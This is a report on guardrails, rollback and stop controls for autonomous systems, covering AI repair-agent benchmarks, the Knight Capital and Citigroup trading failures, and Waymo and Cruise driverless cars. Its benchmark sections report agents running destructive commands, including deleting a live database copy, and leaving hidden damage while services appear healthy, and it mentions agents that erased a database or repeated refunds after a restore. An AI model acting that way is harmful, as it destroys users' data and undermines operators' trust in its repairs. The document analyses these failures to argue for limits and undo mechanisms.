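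### What agents achieved in 2026

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 90 problems, including faulty disks, several failures at once, and overloads that continue after their cause has gone. Several people who worked on STRATUS also worked on SREGym. Clark, Su and colleagues ran each agent three times per problem, with and without brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

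| Agent and model | Repaired, no disturbances | Repaired, with disturbances | Diagnosed and repaired, no disturbances | Diagnosed and repaired, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |

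STRATUS had the highest repair rate, 78.5 percent, which Clark and colleagues credit to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent, came within three percentage points using the same model, and did far better than STRATUS when there were disturbances. Perhaps a passing disturbance makes a good repair look like a failure, and STRATUS undoes it. These results are weaker evidence for undo than the AIOpsLab comparison, because nobody ran STRATUS without undo here.

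Retrying partly makes up for poor understanding. In runs without disturbances, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired about 62 percent of the faults it had misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.8 attempts on those, compared with 1.9 when its diagnosis was right. Such a repair can restore service, but engineers who trust the agent's explanation may then fix the wrong thing. In a test with a faulty disk, STRATUS and Claude Code both blamed the application and never suggested checking the disk.

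*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 12 tasks, such as restoring a damaged database and removing a dead machine from a cluster. Each of 18 combinations of agent and model tried every task three times. The best, Claude Code with the model Fable 5, earned 89.2 percent of the available credit and finished 77.8 percent of its attempts perfectly. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the pairing in SREGym, earned 52.6 percent of the credit, so the SREGym figures probably understate what the best agents could do by late 2026.

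Even so, the best combination left something undone or broken in more than one attempt in five. A company could reasonably let such an agent restart programs and change settings it can restore. The results don't support giving it the unrestricted access that the agents had in InfraBench. A review of their recorded commands found a few that destroyed data, including one that deleted a live copy of a database's contents.

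### Damage that the severity score misses

An agent can satisfy the no-regression rule and still do harm that doesn't affect the score. A weakened password rule or a missing backup, for example, might not cause alerts, broken agreements or unhealthy machines for months.

In one AIOpsLab problem, every program appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed because one service was running the wrong program file. STRATUS caught the fault because it also tests requests before declaring success. Chen and colleagues combine checks on alerts, requests and component health because each gives only a partial view.

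InfraBench shows that agents can make a service look healthy again and still leave problems behind. Agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 percent of those on whether the repair would last (through a restart, for example), and 38.9 percent of those on cleanup. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks, so the cleanup figure may not be typical. In another task, agents repaired a storage system's visible faults but could leave a hidden setting that slowed its recovery.

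Adding everything into one number creates another problem, because an improvement can offset new damage. If a repair to the system with a severity of 15 brings back the unhealthy machine but breaks two more agreements with customers, the score falls by 5 for the machine and rises by 4 for the agreements. It ends at 14, so STRATUS keeps the repair. An operator could instead require that none of the three counts rise, although that would also reject some worthwhile trade-offs.

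An agent can do damage even while looking for the cause of a failure. In InfraBench, 13 of the 18 combinations at least once opened a damaged database before copying its log of recent changes. Opening it first can erase the information needed to recover the database. Anyone writing a list of read-only commands has to account for such side effects.

### Several agents writing at once

STRATUS allows only one agent to change the system at a time, which fits poorly with the argument about scale. If each repair took 14 minutes, a single copy could attempt about 100 a day in sequence. Running several copies on the same system would break the rule's first assumption.

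Suppose a repair lowers severity from 15 to 11, but within the same few minutes an engineer makes an unrelated change that adds 6. STRATUS measures 17, classifies the repair as failed and undoes it, leaving only the engineer's harmful change in place. If STRATUS and the engineer had edited the same settings, restoring the old version could also erase the engineer's work, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files.

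*SAFEFLOW* (2025) coordinates several agents by locking shared resources and giving the most urgent task the lock first. These locks don't protect against software that doesn't use them. *SAFEFLOW* also records which steps depend on which, so when a step fails, it can roll back or replan the steps that relied on it and leave the rest alone.

*Tracking State Footprints* proposes recording everything each task reads and writes. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. If the system aborts a task, it undoes that task's changes and any changes made by tasks that had read them, while unrelated work continues.

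The researchers tried part of this idea on a coding job that they split among several agents. The agents made no errors when they worked one at a time. Running them in parallel cut the time by about 40 percent but produced faulty code, because some agents relied on things that others had changed. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planning agent, which identified the missing dependencies. The corrected plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time. However, the dependencies were found only after a failure, and a failure in a live service can do damage.

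### Undoing changes across several systems

A repair can affect more than the cloud system. An agent might change a Kubernetes setting, add a row to a database and tell an outside company's service to redirect traffic. Each system may have its own way to undo changes, but they all have to return to the same moment, or they will no longer match. STRATUS doesn't try to coordinate rollback across separate systems.

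*Tracking State Footprints* proposes attaching a task's identifier to each of its requests. A coordinating program could then abort the task by restoring saved versions in systems that keep them and running compensating actions in the others. Outside services could also treat an agent's changes as tentative until the agent confirms them. For example, a hosting company might reserve ten new servers but start charging for them only after the agent confirms.

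The proposal leaves open how long services should hold a tentative change before cancelling it. Cancelling too soon would interrupt a legitimate repair that takes hours, while waiting too long would tie up servers that someone else could use.

It also leaves open when to roll back and when to let an agent fix its own partial work. The AIOpsLab results favour rolling back, at least for a model as weak as GPT-4o. A stronger model might recover from its mistakes more often, but rolling back would still be safer for damage the agent hasn't noticed.

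The same paper points out that git makes coding mistakes easy to reverse, but incident response usually has no equivalent. The effects of a repair are visible immediately and often permanent, and there may be no time to ask a person. Repair agents therefore need reliable undo more than coding agents do.

### Actions repeated after a restore

The shop's agent paid the same $60 refund twice because its operator restored it from a checkpoint. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents restored to a point just before an irreversible action repeated it in every trial, while agents that were not restored never did.

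Many services try to prevent duplicate requests by rejecting a second request with the same reference number. This works when a program resends an identical request, but a restored agent writes the request again and may give it a new number, in which case a bank would treat it as a new payment. An attacker who could crash the agent after each payment could collect the money repeatedly.

*ACRFence* sets two rules for a restore. The agent must not repeat an irreversible action, and a credential it has already used up must not become usable again. Both rules require a record that the restore does not change.

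*Tracking State Footprints* derives the reference number from the task's identifier instead of leaving it to the model, so a repeated request carries the same number as before. It also proposes logging every model output and tool response. After a crash, the agent would reuse the logged results up to the point of failure instead of generating new ones. This should work for services that check reference numbers. With other services, the agent needs to find out whether the earlier request went through before it sends another.

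### How little research covers rollback

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found rollback mechanisms in 27 of 435 works, or about 6 percent. It covers research on agents that keep memory or other state between tasks, rather than AI agents in general. Most of the research dates from 2023 to 2026, with some older work on human memory and cognition. The share would be higher among working systems alone, because the total includes benchmarks, surveys and background papers, many of which had no reason to contain a rollback mechanism.

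Another choice biases the figure in the opposite direction. Most of the later searches targeted rollback, deletion, permissions and related topics, because the authors expected to find little on them. A sample of ordinary papers on agent memory would probably contain even fewer rollback mechanisms.

The count of 27 is also uncertain, and the survey gives it as an estimate. When two people independently labelled a sample of 236 works, at least one of them found rollback in 19, but they agreed on only 11. Still, the survey lists 269 works on retrieving stored information, about ten times as many, and relabelling a few papers wouldn't close that gap.

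*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, recommends rollback for agents in the cloud and cites STRATUS in support. But none of the 27 works in the June survey reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's state has become corrupted, or what resources it requires. Similarly, the STRATUS tests count repaired faults but not how often the undo agent restored the exact previous state.

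## Trading limits required by law, and a rollback that made losses worse

Brokers have long let software send orders to stock exchanges, and US and European law requires them to limit what it can do. Two costly failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, involved programs that followed fixed rules, not AI agents. The failures are still useful evidence about guardrails because regulators investigated both firms and published which limits worked, which were missing, and the value of the orders that got through.

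### An incomplete update at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in a software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

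Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

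In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or order marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

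On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

### The unread warnings and the missing limits

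Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Most of Knight's checks came before orders reached the router. Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it. One limit kept order prices within 9.5 percent of the market price, but it did not cover these 212 orders because customers had sent them before the market opened.

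The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order, so nothing enforced it, as with the code freeze at Replit. The firm's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

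Knight had a smaller warning the previous October, when one trading desk kept using test data from a weekend disaster recovery rehearsal after real trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A restore drill can itself do damage if staff don't clear out the test data afterwards.

### How reverting the software spread the fault

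Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders kept arriving, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

The rollback reverted the software but could not undo any trades. It also restored an unsafe version, because Knight had not tested Power Peg since disabling its counter seven years earlier. The team reverted only half of the change, so the servers went back to the old meaning of the flag while incoming orders still used the new one. If Knight had stopped the flagged orders first, removing the new code would probably have been harmless.

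An AI agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the online shop's new agent marks delivered orders as "closed", but the old agent treated "closed" as cancelled and paid a refund. If staff reinstall the old agent without changing the order records, it may refund customers who have received their goods.

The SEC did not estimate how much of Knight's loss came from the attempted fix, but it criticised Knight for having no procedures to guide staff in an incident, especially no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router first would have been better, since it would have worked whatever the cause was. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so looking for the cause first was very expensive.

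### Why most of the trades stood

Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades, which is the stock market's closest equivalent to a rollback. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks that morning but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). The exchange cancelled trades priced at least 30 percent above or below the stock's opening price.

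That threshold came from rules the SEC had approved two years earlier, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010). During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges had picked a 60 percent threshold through a process that investors found confusing. The new rules fixed the thresholds in advance. For most events affecting five to 19 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10 percent away from a reference price. For events affecting 20 or more, the threshold was 30 percent.

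An error that spread across more stocks was therefore harder to undo. Prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 of the stocks in which Knight made over half the trades, so a 10 percent threshold might have covered many more of its trades.

The rules also made no exception for a broker's own malfunction, although an exchange could relax the thresholds when its own systems failed. Cancelling a trade can harm the other party, who may have already acted on it. Suppose an investor buys shares from Knight and makes a second trade to protect against a fall in their price. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the investor still holds the second trade, which now exposes them to a risk they didn't choose. For this reason, four commenters on the rules wanted exchanges to correct the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it.

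Knight wanted to cancel many of its trades, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the refusal to cancel them. She saw no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes" across the market.

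Knight could only offset the trades by making opposite ones. Its buying had pushed up many prices, and The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) attributes the losses to selling the overvalued shares back at lower prices. A group of financial firms rescued Knight, and its shareholders lost 70 percent of their stake. Knight merged with a competitor the following year.

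### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Knight was already violating the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, before it lost any money. The SEC adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and most of it had applied since July 2011. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, including those that let customers trade through them.

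The full text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject certain orders before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that break trading regulations, or that involve shares the person may not trade

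The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A customer that trades through the broker can't run the financial checks on its own orders. The broker may assign some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but only by written contract, and the broker that assigns them remains responsible for them.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the certificate defective because it did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

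Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software updates, routers, incident response, and the link between its capital limits and its orders. The SEC did not require a person to approve each order.

### Testing and stop controls in Europe

The European Union regulates trading algorithms under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. The detailed requirements, known as RTS 6, are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and the UK kept a version of them after leaving the EU. They are more specific than the American rule about testing and stopping:

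| Subject | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | No specific requirement | Tests in an environment separate from live trading, then approval by a designated person |
| First use | No specific requirement | Preset limits on the number of stocks and exchanges, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders |
| Repeated orders | Controls on duplicates and on orders over a short period | Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts the system |
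| Stop control | No specific requirement | Immediate cancellation of any or all unexecuted orders |
| Alerts | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time alerts within five seconds |
| Regular review | At least yearly, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly validation, including stress tests at twice the highest volume of the past six months |

The automatic shutdown might well have limited Knight's losses, because Power Peg kept repeating orders it had already filled. The shutdown works even if nobody has diagnosed the fault or is watching a screen.

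RTS 6 calls the stop control "kill functionality". It cancels only orders that have not yet led to trades, so it could not have reversed any of Knight's 4 million completed trades. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must rehearse their emergency arrangements every year. They have to test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours. A similar test might have shortened PocketOS's wait for the right person at Railway.

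A firm may still send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader who wants the order can't override the block alone.

### Warnings and blocks at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, creating a set of orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened to the orders.

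The trader checked the total, but in only one field. A data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

Citigroup's software had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancelled an order, and a trader could not override it. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. The order set off 711 messages in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click, without scrolling through them. A second window then showed the order's remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

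| What happened to the orders | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system began to execute them | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them partway through | 242 | $163 billion |
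| No control suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled the rest | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half the value, while the soft blocks stopped none of it. One incident can't show how often such warnings prevent mistakes on other days, when a trader may see one message instead of 711. But the second window showed a single, correct figure more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and it didn't prevent the mistake either. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment likewise approved a clearly dangerous command.

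One soft block was supposed to warn about the total value. Because market data was missing, it reported that it could not find the figure and let the trader continue. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, blocks an action if its classifier fails.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on an order's total value since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the entire order. London's hard block applied a $2 billion limit to each stock separately, which was too high to stop many of the individual orders. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had loosened that limit from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

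Slow execution also limited the damage. The algorithm spread its sales over the day, so after 14 minutes it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion, and the trader could still cancel the rest. Even so, it had sold 24 times the intended amount. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4 percent at the same time, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10, after several attempts. The desk covering for absent monitoring staff had not escalated any of 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts it received, and that team sent its first e-mail about the incident 20 minutes after the cancellation.

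The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised it for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had added the $4 billion block in London, cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 percent. Traders could still send orders without anyone else's approval. The new block would allow a $3 billion order, about 50 times what the trader intended, so the lower limit for each stock also matters.

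### Which rules carry over to AI agents

Limits on totals and repetition should work for AI agents with little change. Besides its $100 ceiling on each refund, the online shop could automatically stop refunds after 40 in an hour until an employee restarts them. It could also compare refunds paid with refunds requested, the kind of check Knight's router lacked. Neither control requires understanding why the agent acted. The requirement for exclusive control also carries over, because limits can't reliably restrain an agent that can raise them.

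European regulators have begun to apply the trading rules to AI. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider in their yearly assessments how AI influences their algorithms, as Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains.

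ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining or modifying a machine learning component, or after replacing an outside supplier. It warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. A business that runs its agent on a supplier's model also faces the risk of untested changes, since the supplier may replace the model while the business's own software stays the same.

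ESMA also says the rules apply when an algorithm has set the price, timing or size of an order, even if a person authorises it. Citigroup's error supports that position, since a person confirmed the order twice.

Other parts of the trading rules depend on features that agents' work often lacks. Every share order has a quantity and a price or an estimated value, so software can compare it with a dollar limit. A request to delete a disk has no such figure, and the request that erased PocketOS's database would have passed any spending limit. Organisations have to limit such actions by type or assign values to them in advance.

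Orders also have to pass through a broker to reach an exchange, which gives regulators an obvious place to require checks. An AI agent with a command line, a web browser and a stray access token has many routes to other systems. The nearest equivalent to a broker is a single gateway that handles all the agent's requests, with every other connection blocked. This is harder to set up for a coding agent than for one that only pays refunds.

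Even in trading, a legal requirement has not guaranteed good limits. Knight and Citigroup were both subject to rules on pre-trade controls when their controls failed. ESMA and national regulators reviewed such controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had them, but that firms often set them up and managed them differently, and in ways that were "not always robust".

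## Driverless cars, whose actions cannot be undone

Knight Capital could at least sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but nobody can reverse a car crash that injures someone, and insurance makes up for only part of the harm. Even so, some driverless cars have more autonomy than most software agents. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. California expanded Waymo's autonomy in stages and withdrew some of it in November 2026.

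### Where a car may drive and how it stops

The main guardrail on a driverless car is its operational design domain, the conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to drive itself. These can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A car's domain might cover city streets in light rain but exclude freeways and snow. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for putting driverless cars into public service, requires manufacturers to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside their domain.

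Software can easily enforce some of these limits, for example by checking a map and refusing any route that uses a freeway. It is harder to keep the car off a ramp that a road crew closed with cones an hour ago, because the map may not show the closure and the car has to recognise the cones. The limit then depends on the same system whose mistakes it should contain. A database login without permission to delete doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks deletions whether or not the agent has correctly identified the database.

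When a car can't continue its trip, it needs a safe way to stop. If a sensor fails, for example, the car might pull into a parking space and contact the company's remote staff. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* calls this safe state the minimal risk condition and defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The state's earlier definition, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, was a "low-risk operating condition", which didn't explicitly require the car to stop.

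Reaching this condition doesn't undo anything the car has already done. Stopping can also be dangerous, especially in a freeway lane, so manufacturers must describe how a failing car will move away from traffic where practicable.

### California's three permit stages

California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. As California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains, a manufacturer has to start with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. For an ordinary passenger car that needs no driver, the main requirements are:

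| Permit | Who drives | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | The car, with a trained person ready to take over | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the intended domain, and a safety case |
| Driverless testing | The car alone | 50,000 self-driven miles with a test driver, a safety case, and records of collisions, system failures and hard braking |
| Deployment | The car alone, in public service | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case, and records of collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic lanes |

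A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. The rules don't say how much risk is unreasonable. Charging fares requires separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which approved a Waymo filing on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

A manufacturer also needs an amended permit before it can use a new type of road, enter a new area or raise a car's top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It must update the safety case and complete at least 25,000 test miles across the intended domain. Permission to drive in the city therefore doesn't extend to the freeway, however good the city record is. A company could expand a software agent's permissions in the same way, one type of action at a time.

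The mileage requirements are too small to show that a car is safe. Waymo compares its cars with an estimate that human drivers in the same cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car no better than an average human driver would have an 83 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The safety case and the records of hard braking and system failures therefore have to provide much of the evidence.

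### Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025, before the current rules existed. That month the DMV also enlarged Waymo's permitted area, which had mainly covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Freeway service eventually ran in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

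In May 2026, after Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones, the DMV restricted the service and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reports more than a dozen incidents before the recall. Some cars had driven past signs saying that a ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The remedy was a software update. Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July.

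The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) explains that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite the earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections.

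The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and continued its city service (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On freeways, Waymo had returned to a lower level of autonomy, where a person could intervene.

Waymo issued two more recalls later in November, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One came after the cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

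### What the 82 percent figure measures

Waymo had strong evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers in cities. It reported that through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95 percent.

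Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including crashes that weren't its cars' fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and traffic data for the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are missing from the records. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

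The comparison still has important limits. Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, although it publishes the data and peer-reviewed papers on its approach. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. The total also combines miles driven with many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that these constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

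A smaller independent study also found fewer crashes overall. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo, using more recent data and counting only injury crashes, finds an 84 percent reduction in Austin. Both results can be right, because the crash rate comparison depends heavily on the period and the type of crash.

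### Why a good average did not settle the freeway question

Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison, explaining that it has driven too few miles on them for a meaningful result. The 82 percent figure could therefore support continuing the city service, but it couldn't show whether freeway driving is safe.

The comparison also counts only crashes. Waymo says the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have worsened its score even if the comparison had included freeways. The danger was that a car might enter a closure at speed while workers were in the lane.

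Eleven entries are too few to show that this danger was small. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 24 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. That calculation treats the entries as independent, so the evidence is weaker still if the 11 include the three cars at Burlingame, which all entered the same closure on the same day.

The DMV's legal test allows it to act despite this kind of uncertainty. An "imminent hazard" exists when severe injury is substantially likely unless the agency restricts operations before finishing its investigation. The DMV didn't have to wait for a crash or prove that freeway driving was more dangerous on average. Knight's staff lost money by leaving the system trading while they looked for a fault, and the same delay on a freeway could kill someone.

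The best argument against barring Waymo's cars from freeways is that doing so may have moved passengers into more dangerous cars. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that deploying driverless cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for better ones. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, keeping them off could cause crashes. But nobody had the data to show that, and many passengers could still take a slower Waymo on city streets. The DMV also had evidence of a specific fault that remained after one attempt to fix it.

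### Cruise and the danger of an untested fallback

A driverless car can also cause harm while moving to a safe position. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, adding to her injuries.

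Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision because it gets the car out of traffic. A later engineering review for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The fallback worked as designed, but in this case the car should have stayed still.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The agency considered the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. The California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

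The DMV treated Waymo more leniently than Cruise, probably for two reasons. Waymo's known failures were mostly on freeways, so barring freeways removed most of the danger, whereas a Cruise car could have pulled over wrongly on any street. A narrow restriction also requires the regulator to trust what the company tells it, and the DMV no longer trusted Cruise. The DMV could have stopped Waymo's city service too, because the 2026 rules allow an immediate suspension when a car's driving system is under an open recall.

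Cruise's crash shows why a fallback needs its own tests. Ordinary driving rarely tests it, because a car may cover thousands of miles without an emergency. A useful test starts after something has gone wrong, for example with a dummy under the car, a broken sensor or a blocked hard shoulder. It should also check whether the car remains still when it should. California's mileage requirements set no minimum number of such tests, although the safety case must cover known hazards and how the company tests for them.

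The current rules address part of the problem by requiring that remote staff be able to stop a car in its path and keep it stopped. This might not have helped in the Cruise crash, because a person would have had to understand the situation before the car moved again. Waymo's recall over police hand signals suggests that cars still had trouble staying stopped three years later.

### Withdrawing permission instead of reversing an action

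Barring Waymo from freeways withdrew permission for a class of future actions, and the June recall changed the software. If a car had injured a worker, neither measure would have reversed the injury.

California was able to quickly withdraw Waymo's permission to drive on freeways because it had already divided the company's permission into parts. The DMV can limit the roads and areas a company's cars use, the hours and weather they drive in, and the size of the fleet, or it can require a person in the car. If Waymo's permit had been all or nothing, the DMV would have had to choose between ending Waymo's whole driverless service in California and accepting the freeway risk. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force while it waits.

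Still, the order came six days after the Burlingame incident. A stop control within the company could take effect much sooner. California requires one for emergencies. When local officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Sending companies a list of construction closures in a similar way could protect road crews without relying on each car to recognise cones, if someone kept the list up to date.

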